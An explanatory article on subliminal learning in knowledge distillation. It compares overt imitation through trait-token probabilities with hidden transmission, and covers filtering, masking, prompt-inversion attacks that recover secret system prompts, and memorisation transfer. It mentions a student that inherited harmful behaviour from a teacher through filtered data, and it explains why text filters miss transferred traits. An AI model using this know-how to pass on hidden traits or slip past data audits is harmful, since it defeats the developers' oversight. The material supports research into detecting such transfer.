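# Overt imitation and hidden transmission of traits when a student is trained on its teacher's full token probabilities

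## Distillation, token probabilities and subliminal learning

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. It is usually used because large models are expensive to run, and a smaller model that imitates a large one well can do much of the same work. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

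A student can be trained on the text its teacher language model writes, or on the probability the teacher gives, at each point in a text, to every word that might come next. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by a teacher that loves owls. They called this subliminal learning, meaning a student's acquisition of a teacher's trait from training data semantically unrelated to that trait. Their language-model students trained on text alone. When a student trains on probabilities instead, its target includes a probability for the word "owl" at every position, even in the middle of a list of numbers, so a student that ends up fond of owls may simply have copied those probabilities.

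### Logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia-160M, the small open model behind most of the experiments of Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a raw score for each of them. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

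p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The exponential function never reaches zero, so every token has some probability at every position. After "285, 574," a model may put nearly all its probability on digits, but "owl" and "teapot" still get some. Hinton and colleagues, working with image classifiers, thought these small probabilities were worth keeping. In their example, a good classifier will hardly ever mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

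### How the student trains

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student's prediction lies from some target. Gradient descent then adjusts the student's weights in small steps to bring the loss down. The standard loss for language models is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the target probability of token v, q(v) is the student's probability of v after the same preceding text, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Forms of distillation differ in what they use for p and in where the text comes from.

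In sampled-text distillation, or hard-label distillation, the student trains on text written by the teacher as it would on any other document. The target assigns a probability of 1 to the token the teacher wrote and 0 to every other token, so the loss at each position reduces to −log q(y), where y is the teacher's token. This method needs only the teacher's text. It is the only option for many commercial models because their interfaces do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out.

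Full-distribution distillation, which also goes by the names soft-label and logit distillation, uses the teacher's whole distribution as p. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split the cross-entropy into two parts: the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore means lowering the divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric, and both directions are in use. With p for the teacher and q for the student, they are:

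Forward KL: D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

Reverse KL: D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)]

The forward divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher might produce. The reverse divergence weights each token by the student's own probability, which penalises the student for putting probability on tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce. A student too small to match the teacher exactly will approximate it differently depending on which divergence is used. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the better direction depended on the task.

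Storing the teacher's full distribution takes a great deal of space, because it means saving tens of thousands of numbers for every position in a training corpus. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) gives this as the reason for top-K distillation, which keeps only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position. Implementations differ in how they treat the retained probabilities. Tang and colleagues leave them as they are, while Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, rescale them to sum to one. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, prove that storing only the top K gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution, and they propose randomly sampling the tokens to keep instead.

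Distillation can drop nearly all of the vocabulary from the target without visible harm to ability. Ghita and Desai distilled between models of the Qwen3 family and kept 0.01% of the vocabulary, which would be 15 tokens out of 150,000. They saw no loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, although the student agreed less well with the teacher's complete distribution. In a second family, Nemotron Nano, students needed 0.1%, and below that they failed to close their reasoning sections properly. The cut also matters for the transmission of traits, because it determines whether a token such as "owl" is in the target at all.

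In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. This is meant to address a mismatch between training and use, since a student trained on text written by others must later continue from its own, including mistakes its training never covered. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the student write a continuation, compute the teacher's distribution at every position, and move the student's distributions towards the teacher's. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation, treats the source of the text and the choice of divergence as separate settings. People often pair on-policy training with the reverse divergence and teacher-written text with the forward one, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) stresses that the two choices are conceptually distinct. Tang and colleagues use on-policy text with both divergences, applying the reverse one over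 the full vocabulary and the forward one in their top-K runs.

Developers use full distributions at two stages. One is pretraining, the first stage on general text, where a large model can compute token probabilities for existing documents and a smaller one can learn from them. Tang and colleagues describe this as common practice and cite Google's Gemma models. Anshumann and colleagues tested their sparse version on students of 300 million to 3 billion parameters. The other stage is post-training, which shapes a pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist, and where on-policy distillation is spreading. Song and Zheng list several purposes of distillation, including compressing a large model, merging several specialists into one, and teaching behaviour that at first requires extra context. On-policy training suits this later stage because it needs a student that can already write. Agarwal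 and colleagues assume a student that produces text of adequate quality, which one starting from random weights cannot do.

### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues used sampled text in all their language-model experiments. In the best-known case, they made a teacher from a base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by adding an instruction to love owls. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reuses the original code and prints the instruction, which begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then received prompts to continue short lists of numbers, and a filter discarded every answer that did not fit a strict numerical format. In the reproduction, each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, of which the experimenters kept 10,000 after filtering.

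The student was a fresh copy of the same base model, without the instruction about owls. It trained on the surviving number lists and then answered questions such as "What's your favorite animal?". To account for any change that training on numbers might cause by itself, a control student went through the same steps with numbers from a teacher that had no instruction. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* gives the same two figures for owls. Its title quotes another student, trained on similarly filtered data from a teacher that had behaved harmfully.

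The filter may have missed something. Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the trait by hand and with language models as classifiers, and found nothing reliable. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait-bearing teacher's number lists from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Neither check proves that the numbers contain no readable hint of owls, but a hint that people, language models and a trained classifier all missed would be unlike an ordinary mention.

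The strongest evidence that the signal lies outside the meaning of the data came from changing the student. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano shifted the preferences of a student based on the same model, but had no such effect on one based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. If the numbers had meant "owl", the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to learn that too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit to each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is probably because both descend from the same checkpoint. A theorem in the same work also ties the effect to teacher and student having the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since reported transfer between small models with different starting weights, though it was typically much weaker.

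The effect is real but varies between models and set-ups. van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B but found almost none in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, the effect was reversed for some animals, and students trained on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher named elephants less often than the control did. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices. They found that transfer rose and then fell as those matrices grew, vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened when the system prompt at testing differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer in Pythia-160M while training all the weights. This refutes the general claim in Nief and colleagues' title, but their results on larger chat models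 are still a warning that the outcome depends heavily on details of the set-up.

Nief and colleagues describe the owl student's training as standard supervised fine-tuning, so the target at each position was one token that the teacher had written and the filter had passed. The target did not favour "owl" at any position. The original work trained a student to match some of its teacher's logits only in a side experiment with a small image classifier.

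### When the training target is a distribution

A researcher can check that the training text does not mention owls by reading it or searching it for forbidden words. In full-distribution distillation, however, the student also trains on the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, including "owl", and filtering the text does not remove these probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues derive that, at temperature 1, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit for token v is q(v) − p(v), the student's probability minus the target's. Gradient descent moves the logit the opposite way. Suppose that at some point in a list of numbers the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.0001 (both figures are invented). With the full distribution as target, training pushes the student's logit for "owl" up in proportion to the difference, 0.0009.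 With sampled text, the sampled token is a number, so the target for "owl" is 0 and training pushes that logit slightly down. Over a very large sample the two methods would agree on average, because the teacher would write "owl" at that point about once in a thousand times, but the filter removes exactly those samples.

The choice of divergence changes the size of the push. Under reverse KL, the push also scales with the student's own probability for the token. In this example, if the two distributions otherwise agreed, it would still be upward but roughly a quarter as strong.

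*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows in a harder case that token probabilities can transmit part of what a teacher has learned even when the text is filtered. The teacher, a Qwen3.6 model, had learned a numerical task. The experimenters removed from the transfer data every prompt and response that contained digits or words from the task's instructions. A student trained on the teacher's logits over this text learned part of the task, while one trained on the teacher's sampled tokens did worse than always guessing the average answer. The distributions therefore carried information about the task that the student did not get from the sampled text. Filtering the text cannot show whether this information included the probabilities of the digits themselves.

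A student can therefore acquire a trait from its teacher in two ways. In overt imitation, the student acquires the trait because the training target raises the probability of trait tokens (tokens that directly express it, such as "owl" for a preference for owls). In hidden transmission, the student acquires the trait from parts of the training target whose content is unrelated to it.

Tang and colleagues found an example of overt imitation. They fine-tuned a teacher on invented documents describing bears as people's favorite animal, then had a student write continuations of ordinary prose, which they screened for "bear" and related words. The student was trained on the teacher's token probabilities for those continuations and acquired the preference. With the loss limited to the teacher's ten most likely tokens, they then masked 43 animal-name tokens, removing them from the loss. Transfer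 fell drastically, which shows that much of the apparent transmission through bear-free text had depended on the probabilities of animal names. Some transfer remained after masking, and overt imitation through those names can't explain it.

The owl experiment is an example of hidden transmission. The student was trained to produce numbers, so its fondness for owls had to come from some pattern in them.

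Masking the trait token does not cleanly separate overt imitation from hidden transmission. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed the name of a commercial entity from the loss, but the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. Madl traces the rise to neighbouring tokens in the model's output layer, many of them related to the name in meaning. A student that learns to like owls from raised probabilities for "feather" and "nocturnal" has not copied the word "owl", but its training target was still related to owls.

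## How much more a probability distribution reveals than a sampled token

In sampled-text distillation, the student gets one token at each position. On average, that token carries as much information as the entropy of the distribution it was sampled from. For Pythia-160M, which has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the maximum is log₂ 50,304, or about 15.6 bits, reached only if all the tokens are equally likely. A trained model's predictions are usually far less even. If the teacher gives two numbers a probability of one half each, for example, the sampled token carries one bit.

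In full-distribution distillation the student gets 50,304 probabilities at the same position. They are not 50,304 independent facts, because of the way a model computes them. The model first turns the preceding text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, whose length is the model's hidden width. It then multiplies the hidden state h by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

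z = Wh

Every possible set of logits therefore lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than the hidden width. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this to compress a distribution without loss. The softmax function discards only one thing, a constant added to all the logits, and subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels that constant:

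log p(v) − log p(u) = z(v) − z(u) = (w(v) − w(u)) · h

Here w(v) is the row of W for token v. Each difference gives one linear equation in the hidden state, so about d of them are enough to determine the hidden state of a model with hidden width d. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens and, by an estimate that Nazir and colleagues cite, a hidden width of around 4,600. At 16 bits per number, 4,600 numbers take 73,600 bits, while one token sampled from that vocabulary carries at most 16.6 bits. The larger figure is a storage size, and most of those bits will describe the preceding text and the language in general, with little about any particular trait of the teacher.

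The same algebra implies that masking one token's probability does not remove the information it held. If an experimenter deleted the probability of "owl", someone who had the teacher's output matrix and the probabilities of enough other tokens could solve for the hidden state and then calculate the missing value. A student does not have the teacher's output matrix and does not solve such equations.

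### The gradient from each signal

Let p_T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) the student's, both after the same preceding text, and let t(v) be whatever target the student trains on. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ t(v) log p_S(v). Since log p_S(v) equals z(v) − log Σ exp(z(u)), where z now stands for the student's logits, the loss is also:

L = −Σ t(v) z(v) + [Σ t(v)] log Σ exp(z(u))

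Differentiating with respect to one logit gives −t(v) from the first term. The second gives the student's probability for v, multiplied by the total of the target:

∂L/∂z(v) = [Σ t(u)] p_S(v) − t(v)

Anshumann and colleagues derive this general form, which also covers targets that do not add up to one. For targets that do, the two kinds of distillation give:

Full distribution: p_S(v) − p_T(v)

Sampled token y: p_S(v) − 1[v = y]

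The expression 1[v = y] equals 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. The teacher writes v with probability p_T(v), so over many draws 1[v = y] averages to p_T(v) and the sampled gradient averages to the full gradient. This holds for the student's weights as well as its logits. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Distillation with Errors* that, for a fixed context and fixed weights, backpropagation multiplies the logit gradient by a fixed matrix, so the averages still match. Unfiltered sampled text therefore gives the student a noisy version of the signal it would get from the teacher's full distributions over the same contexts.

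Sampling noise can be large for a rare token. Suppose the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 0.030 and the student gives it 0.001. A single sample sets the target for "owl" to 0 about 97% of the time and to 1 otherwise. The standard deviation of that target is 0.17, about six times the 0.029 difference between teacher and student. The student would need roughly 35 samples from the same context for the error in their average to shrink to the size of that difference. Training corpora seldom repeat a context that often, so the averaging has to happen across many similar contexts.

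In practice, a small number of tokens sampled from the teacher does seem to give nearly the same gradient as its full distributions. Anshumann and colleagues compared gradients for a student of 300 million parameters on one large batch of text. When they drew tokens at random from the teacher, about 12 different ones per position, the gradient was within 4° of the one from the full distributions and had the same length. When they kept only the teacher's 12 most likely tokens, the gradient was 58° away and 2.4 times as long. Keeping the top 300 still left it 30° away.

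Top-K distillation does worse here because its error is a bias, which more data does not average out. In the version that Anshumann and colleagues analyse, every token outside the top K has a target of zero. The general formula then gives the token's logit a positive gradient, so training pushes the logit down. If "owl" ranks just outside the top K, the student learns to give it less probability at that position, even if the teacher gives it thirty times as much probability as the student does.

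Random sampling, however, can greatly reduce the computation needed for distillation while still letting the trait token influence the student. Zhang and Li calculate the logit gradient, then pass only a small random part of it back through the output matrix. Their method repeatedly picks one token to which the student gives too much probability and one to which it gives too little, each with a chance proportional to the size of the error. They used eight such pairs per position, so each position's update involved at most 16 tokens from the vocabulary. On held-out text, the student's divergence from its teacher was 0.3950, against 0.3947 for a student trained with the exact gradient. "Owl" would seldom be among the 16, but over many positions its updates would add up to the same total as in ordinary full-distribution distillation.

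### What a filter removes

Suppose an experimenter samples tokens from the teacher at one position and discards every "owl". Among the remaining samples, each other token v appears with probability p_T(v) / [1 − p_T(owl)]. Training the student on these samples therefore has the same average effect as training it on the teacher's full distribution with the probability of "owl" set to zero and the other probabilities scaled up by a common factor to sum to one.

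A full distribution gets no such edit unless the experimenter makes it on purpose.

An example with an invented vocabulary of three tokens shows how much more a probability distribution reveals than a sampled token. The teacher likes owls, and both teacher and student are partway through a list of numbers.

| | "7" | "12" | "owl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
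| Teacher's probability | 0.560 | 0.410 | 0.030 |
| Gradient from the full distribution | 0.040 | −0.011 | −0.029 |
| Gradient with the target for "owl" set to zero | 0.023 | −0.024 | 0.001 |
| Gradient with "owl" removed from both softmaxes | 0.023 | −0.023 | 0 |

Before rounding, each row of gradients sums to zero because both distributions sum to one, so a push up on one token always comes with a push down on others.

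With the full distribution, the gradient for "owl" is negative, so training raises its logit, which is overt imitation. The logit for "7" falls by more than it would based on the two numbers alone, because some of the probability that moves to "owl" comes from "7".

Setting the target for "owl" to zero and rescaling the rest changes the teacher's distribution to about (0.577, 0.423, 0), and the upward push on "owl" becomes a very small downward one. For the last row, the experimenter removes "owl" from both models' logits before computing either softmax. The student's distribution then becomes about (0.601, 0.399), the teacher's stays at (0.577, 0.423), and "owl" gets no direct push.

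A difference of 0.023 remains between the two models' preferences for "7" and "12". It is the only possible hidden signal in this example, and it may have nothing to do with owls. A teacher can also differ from its student because it is larger, or because fine-tuning of any kind has slightly shifted its probabilities. Separating these effects from the trait's requires a control, such as a student trained on a similar teacher without the trait.

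The two ways of masking give almost the same numbers here, but their effects can differ during training. With a target of zero, the downward push on "owl" equals the student's own probability for it. If the student acquired a liking for owls from the other tokens, and its probability for "owl" at this position rose to 0.2, the push against it would also rise to 0.2. Zeroing the target can therefore suppress the effect an experiment is trying to measure, although it more closely matches what filtering does to sampled text. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from both models' logits before the softmax, and Madl likewise left the trait token out of the loss for both models.

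Even then, the student's logit for "owl" can change. Training adjusts the hidden state to fit "7" and "12", and the logit for "owl" depends on the same hidden state. The geometry of the output matrix determines how much the adjustment changes that logit.

*Beyond Owls* applied the text filter to the student's training target, the teacher's token probabilities. At each position, the experimenters took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, masked any that the filter would have removed from the text, and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. The logit-trained student therefore cannot have learned any of the numerical task by copying the teacher's probabilities for digits or other words that the filter covers.

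Real filters usually discard whole documents, which has wider effects than deleting a single token. Let s(c) be the probability that the teacher, continuing from a text c, will reach the end without writing anything forbidden. In the documents that survive, token v follows c with probability:

p_T(v | c) · s(cv) / s(c)

Here cv is the text c with v added. The formula gives "owl" a probability of zero, since s is zero for any text that contains it, but it also lowers the probability of words that tend to lead to owls. If half of the teacher's documents that continue with "hooting" later mention an owl, and none that continue with an alternative do, the filter halves the frequency of "hooting" relative to the alternatives. The filter also changes how often each context appears. The frequency of a text c after filtering is proportional to its original frequency multiplied by s(c), so passages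 likely to lead to owls become rarer.

Both adjustments should be small in lists of numbers, where hardly anything makes a later "owl" more likely, and larger in ordinary prose. When the student trains on the teacher's full distributions over filtered documents, filtering still changes which contexts the student sees, but the target at each remaining position is the teacher's unedited distribution.

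### Recovering hidden prompts

Privacy research on language models provides direct evidence of how much information a distribution contains. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone who sees only a model's next-token probabilities can recover the preceding text. This matters in practice for commercial services that put a secret prompt before the user's input.

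Researchers collected 2.33 million instructions, ran them through Llama-2 7B, and trained a second model to reconstruct each instruction from Llama-2's probabilities for the single next token. The second model recovered 27% of held-out instructions word for word, and 23% when the probabilities came from the chat version of Llama-2. A similar model given only text written by the chat version recovered none exactly, although it often got many of the words right.

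Much of the useful information was in the unlikely tokens. When Morris and colleagues kept only the K largest probabilities, reconstruction stayed poor until K covered nearly the whole distribution. Likely tokens were individually more useful, but there are tens of thousands of unlikely ones.

Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the distributions from many successive steps of the model's answer, which their compression made practical. For Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of held-out instructions exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On programming prompts unlike those used in training, they recovered 60%, compared with 17%. With a single step, their method recovered 24%, about the same as the earlier one, so the gain came from using more steps.

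Some of that gain comes from the model's text. Chat models often paraphrase their prompts, and in one case from Nazir and colleagues, the word "fear" in the answer reveals "afraid" in the prompt. In other cases, a prompt word became recoverable at a step where the model wrote something unrelated.

The gap between text and probabilities is also smaller than the first experiment suggests. Nazir and colleagues include a later text-based method, output-to-prompt, which recovered 21% of the held-out instructions given to Llama 2 Chat. This is expected if text is a noisy view of the distributions behind it. A better method can extract much of the same information from text, but the newest probability-based method still recovered more than twice as many prompts.

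Users can sometimes recover probabilities that a service withholds. Some services return only text but let the user add a bias to the logit of a chosen token. Morris and colleagues searched for the smallest bias that makes the token the model's top choice. This bias equals the gap between the token's log-probability and that of the leading token, so repeating the search for every token reconstructs the whole distribution. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this takes about 100,000 searches. Nazir and colleagues need only a few thousand because the model's hidden width limits which distributions it can produce.

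These results are relevant to the owl experiment because its teacher got its trait from a hidden instruction to love owls. Such an instruction leaves traces throughout the teacher's distributions, even where the teacher writes only numbers. But system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, were much harder to recover than ordinary instructions. On a word-overlap score with a maximum of 100, the method of Nazir and colleagues reached 89 for ordinary instructions but only 38 and 34 for two collections of system prompts. Their recovery model had also been trained on about two million examples of this task, whereas a student in distillation gets no training in recovering prompts.

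### Learning memorised items that the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether ordinary distillation can pass on facts that are absent from the student's training examples. They trained a teacher on inputs with random labels, which it could only memorise because no rule connected the labels to the inputs. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels (its probabilities for every possible label) for some of the inputs and tested it on the rest. A student trained on the random labels alone would do no better than chance.

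Their language-model experiment used GPT-2 as a classifier. Each of the 6,000 inputs was a sequence of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21.3%, 52.4% and 65.2%, respectively, of the sequences they had not seen, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

Teacher and students in that case both started from the same kind of pretrained GPT-2, so the result cannot show whether soft labels would do this without shared starting weights, but simpler models can. In logistic regression with two classes, the teacher's logit is a weighted sum of its inputs, so each logit gives the student one linear equation in the teacher's weights. If there are 1,600 weights, 1,600 independent equations are enough to solve for them. A teacher of that size can memorise 2,000 random labels. A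 student that receives its logits for 1,600 of these items can calculate the teacher's weights exactly and use them to work out the other 400 labels. In Behrens and Zdeborová's calculation, accuracy on the unseen items passed 99% when the student had almost exactly as many logits as the teacher had weights. The 1,600 labels alone, at one bit each, would not have been enough to determine the weights. Starting weights don't matter here because the student gets its weights by solving the equations.

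Neural networks with one hidden layer showed the effect too. In most runs the student was the same size as the teacher, and with enough soft labels it could reach 100% accuracy on the unseen items. In others, Behrens and Zdeborová kept the teacher at 500 hidden units and varied the student from 100 to 2,000. Students that differed in size from the teacher could not have started from a copy of its weights, but they also beat chance on the unseen items.

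In a network with 100 classes, the experimenters removed every training input that belonged to one class but left that class's entry in the soft labels of all the other inputs. The student still recognised unseen members of the missing class at a high rate. When they instead kept the inputs and set the class's entry to zero in the soft labels of inputs from all the other classes, accuracy on that class dropped sharply and accuracy on the rest barely changed. The effect is not hidden transmission, because the student seems to have learned about the class mainly from the probabilities assigned to that class, much as it could learn about owls from the probability of "owl".

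In this test, Behrens and Zdeborová zeroed the class's entry but left the class in the student's softmax. By the gradient formula, training therefore also pushed the student towards giving that class no probability on thousands of inputs. The drop in accuracy could come from the missing information, this push, or both. Removing the class from both the teacher's and the student's softmax would separate the two effects.

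Temperature also matters a great deal. The GPT-2 runs and the experiment with the missing class used a temperature of 20, which raises small probabilities far above their usual level. In a related experiment with small transformers learning modular addition, a temperature of 0.1 made the soft labels so close to ordinary labels that the student's results no longer depended on which teacher it had.

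### Information that the student does not learn

A distribution can contain information that has almost no influence on training. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, and the gradient for a token is never larger than the greater of the two models' probabilities for it. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the student gives it 10⁻⁶, the probabilities differ by a factor of ten, but the gradient is only 9 × 10⁻⁶.

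Morris and colleagues observed the effect of this weighting when they replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia text with a synonym and compared the model's later predictions for the two versions. The KL divergence between the predictions could fall to zero as the distance from the changed word grew, but many of the stored digits still differed. The distribution therefore still contained information about the earlier word, in differences that barely affect KL divergence.

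Squared error on the logits, by contrast, weights all tokens equally. If the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' logits, the gradient for each token is that difference. Taking log-probabilities as the logits in the three-token example, the difference is about 3.4 for "owl" and 0.07 for "7". The gradient for "owl" is therefore nearly fifty times as large as the gradient for "7", whereas under KL divergence it is somewhat smaller. Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation at a high temperature comes close to matching logits by squared error. This helps explain why students could learn so much from soft labels at a temperature of 20. Those results may therefore overstate how much students learn at temperatures near 1, which are more usual for language models.

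Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found very little transfer of memorised text under more ordinary conditions. They fine-tuned a teacher, Pythia 12B, on a million passages from the web, then trained a student based on Pythia 1.4B on the same passages with the teacher's full distributions, at a temperature of 2. A baseline model of the student's size trained on the passages in the normal way. A model counted as having memorised a passage if, given its first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student memorised only 18 of these (0.9%), even though it had trained on all of them with the teacher's probabilities for every token.

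Full token probabilities carry more information than sampled text, but training on them can pass on fewer of the teacher's memorised passages. Borkar and colleagues report that students trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorised. A plausible reason is that when a teacher writes out a memorised passage, the training target puts all of its probability on the memorised words, whereas a full distribution at a temperature of 2 leaves some of it on the alternatives.

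The two studies of memorisation differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap between their results. The GPT-2 students were as large as their teacher, trained for 200 passes over the data and had to name one class. The Pythia student was about a ninth of its teacher's size, made four passes and had to reproduce 50 tokens without a mistake. A memorised passage affects the teacher's predictions mostly within that passage, whereas a general preference, such as one for owls, can shift them slightly at a great many positions, and these small shifts can add up.

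## Overt imitation through the trait's own token probabilities

According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, a bias is expected to transfer when the student trains on the teacher's full next-token distribution, and the puzzle is why it also transfers through sampled tokens. Overt imitation is the simple explanation for transfer through the full distribution. Tang and colleagues tested how much of this transfer it explains by distilling a preference for bears from one small model into another, then removing animal names from the training target.

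### A teacher that likes bears

The teacher started as Pythia-160M. The experimenters wanted it to pick up the preference from ordinary-looking prose, so they had Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, write 10,000 short documents in the style of the Pile, the public text collection Pythia was pretrained on. The documents imitate web pages, Wikipedia articles, medical abstracts, and posts from StackExchange and Hacker News. Each has its own topic and mentions the popularity of bears in passing. One describes an autumn festival in a market town where children carry bear-shaped lanterns more often than any other kind. The experimenters then removed repetitive documents and any that were only negative about bears, which left about 8,000.

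The measure of the preference is p(bear), the average probability of "bear" after 50 prompts such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the". Fine-tuning on the documents raised p(bear) from 0.0010 to 0.276.

To control for the effects of fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues made placebo teachers from the same base model with the same training recipe, but on documents that contain a neutral detail, such as a model lighthouse on a library shelf, and never mention animals. They generated 60,000 such documents and removed any that referred to animals, using a list of about 800 animal-related terms and two language-model judges. They then matched about 8,000 of the remaining documents one to one with the bear documents by style, voice and length. A control student learned from a placebo teacher under otherwise identical conditions. Transfer here means the student's p(bear) minus the control's.

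### From the teacher's probabilities to the student's answers

The student was a fresh copy of Pythia-160M with a small LoRA adapter. At each training step, it received 32 prompts, each the first 64 tokens of a Pile document, and continued each one for up to 128 tokens. The teacher then scored the continuations, as is usual in on-policy distillation. A full run took 625 steps, or 20,000 prompts.

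Two word filters kept mentions of animals out of this text. The first checked the Pile documents against a list of 238 words and rejected 3,126 of 24,126. The second checked the student's newly written continuations at every step and excluded a whole continuation from the loss if it contained "bear", a related word such as "grizzly" or "teddy", the name of another animal, or a general term such as "wildlife".

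Suppose the student writes "Volunteers painted the banner with a picture of a ship". The sentence passes the filter, but just before "ship", a teacher trained on the bear documents might give "bear" a probability of 0.02 where the student gives it 0.0005 (invented figures). The loss compares the whole distributions, so it includes this gap, and training raises the student's logit for "bear".

The main runs used reverse KL, under which the push on that logit is weak at first and grows as the student learns. In this example, if the two distributions otherwise agree, the push starts at 0.0019 and reaches 0.0070 by the time the student gives "bear" a probability of 0.005.

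The student never sees the favourite-animal prompts in training, but the same weights compute the logit for "bear" in every context, so a rise learned in ordinary prose can carry over to those prompts. Under the softmax function, adding a constant to a logit multiplies the token's odds, so the same rise changes the probability more in some contexts than in others. If training multiplied the odds of "bear" by 40 everywhere, a probability of one in a million would rise to only about 0.00004, while a probability of 0.001 after a favourite-animal prompt would rise to nearly 0.04.

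The preference transferred quickly. After 5,024 continuations, in runs with several animals and base models, every student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain at that point ranged from 0.09 to 0.31, depending on the animal, and it peaked at 0.16 to 0.43 after 20,000 to 60,000 continuations.

Across runs for bears, cats, dogs and eagles, the filter excluded about a quarter of the continuations by students of biased teachers, against about one in 25 for the controls. The excluded share of the students' continuations grew during training, which makes sense if they wrote about the animal more often as they acquired the preference. Tang and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B look for subtler references in a sample of the continuations that passed. It flagged 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'. The difference is about one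 continuation in 500, so the filtered text was nearly, but not entirely, free of references to the animal.

### How the teacher's documents change the transfer

If students copy the probability of "bear" from ordinary prose, the teacher's predictions in ordinary prose should matter more than its answers to favourite-animal prompts. A teacher can favour "bear" in one setting and not the other. Tang and colleagues made several versions of the bear documents and kept the student's training the same. They used five teachers for each version and two students for each teacher.

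In one comparison, researchers deleted the sentences about bears from 50%, 75%, 87.5% or all of about 8,000 documents. Transfer fell steadily as more documents lost these sentences, and almost disappeared when no document mentioned bears. The teacher's p(bear), however, changed little until fewer than a quarter of the documents still had them. Overt imitation would predict this if a teacher trained on fewer documents that mention bears gives "bear" less probability on an arbitrary page, but completes "My favorite animal is the" much as before.

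The position of the sentences also affected transfer. Students inherited far less bias from teachers whose documents mentioned bears only in the first quarter than from teachers whose documents mentioned them only in the last quarter, although the two groups of teachers were about equally biased. With about 2,000 documents, the teachers with early mentions were actually more biased. Early mentions transferred least at every number of documents tried, from about 500 to about 8,000.

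A possible reason is that the loss covers only the tokens after the 64-token prompt. The example documents that Tang and colleagues print for these versions have fewer than 200 words, so their first quarter ends roughly where the loss begins. A teacher that has learned to mention bears near the start of a document may therefore raise the probability of "bear" mostly within the prompt, where the student gets no training. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

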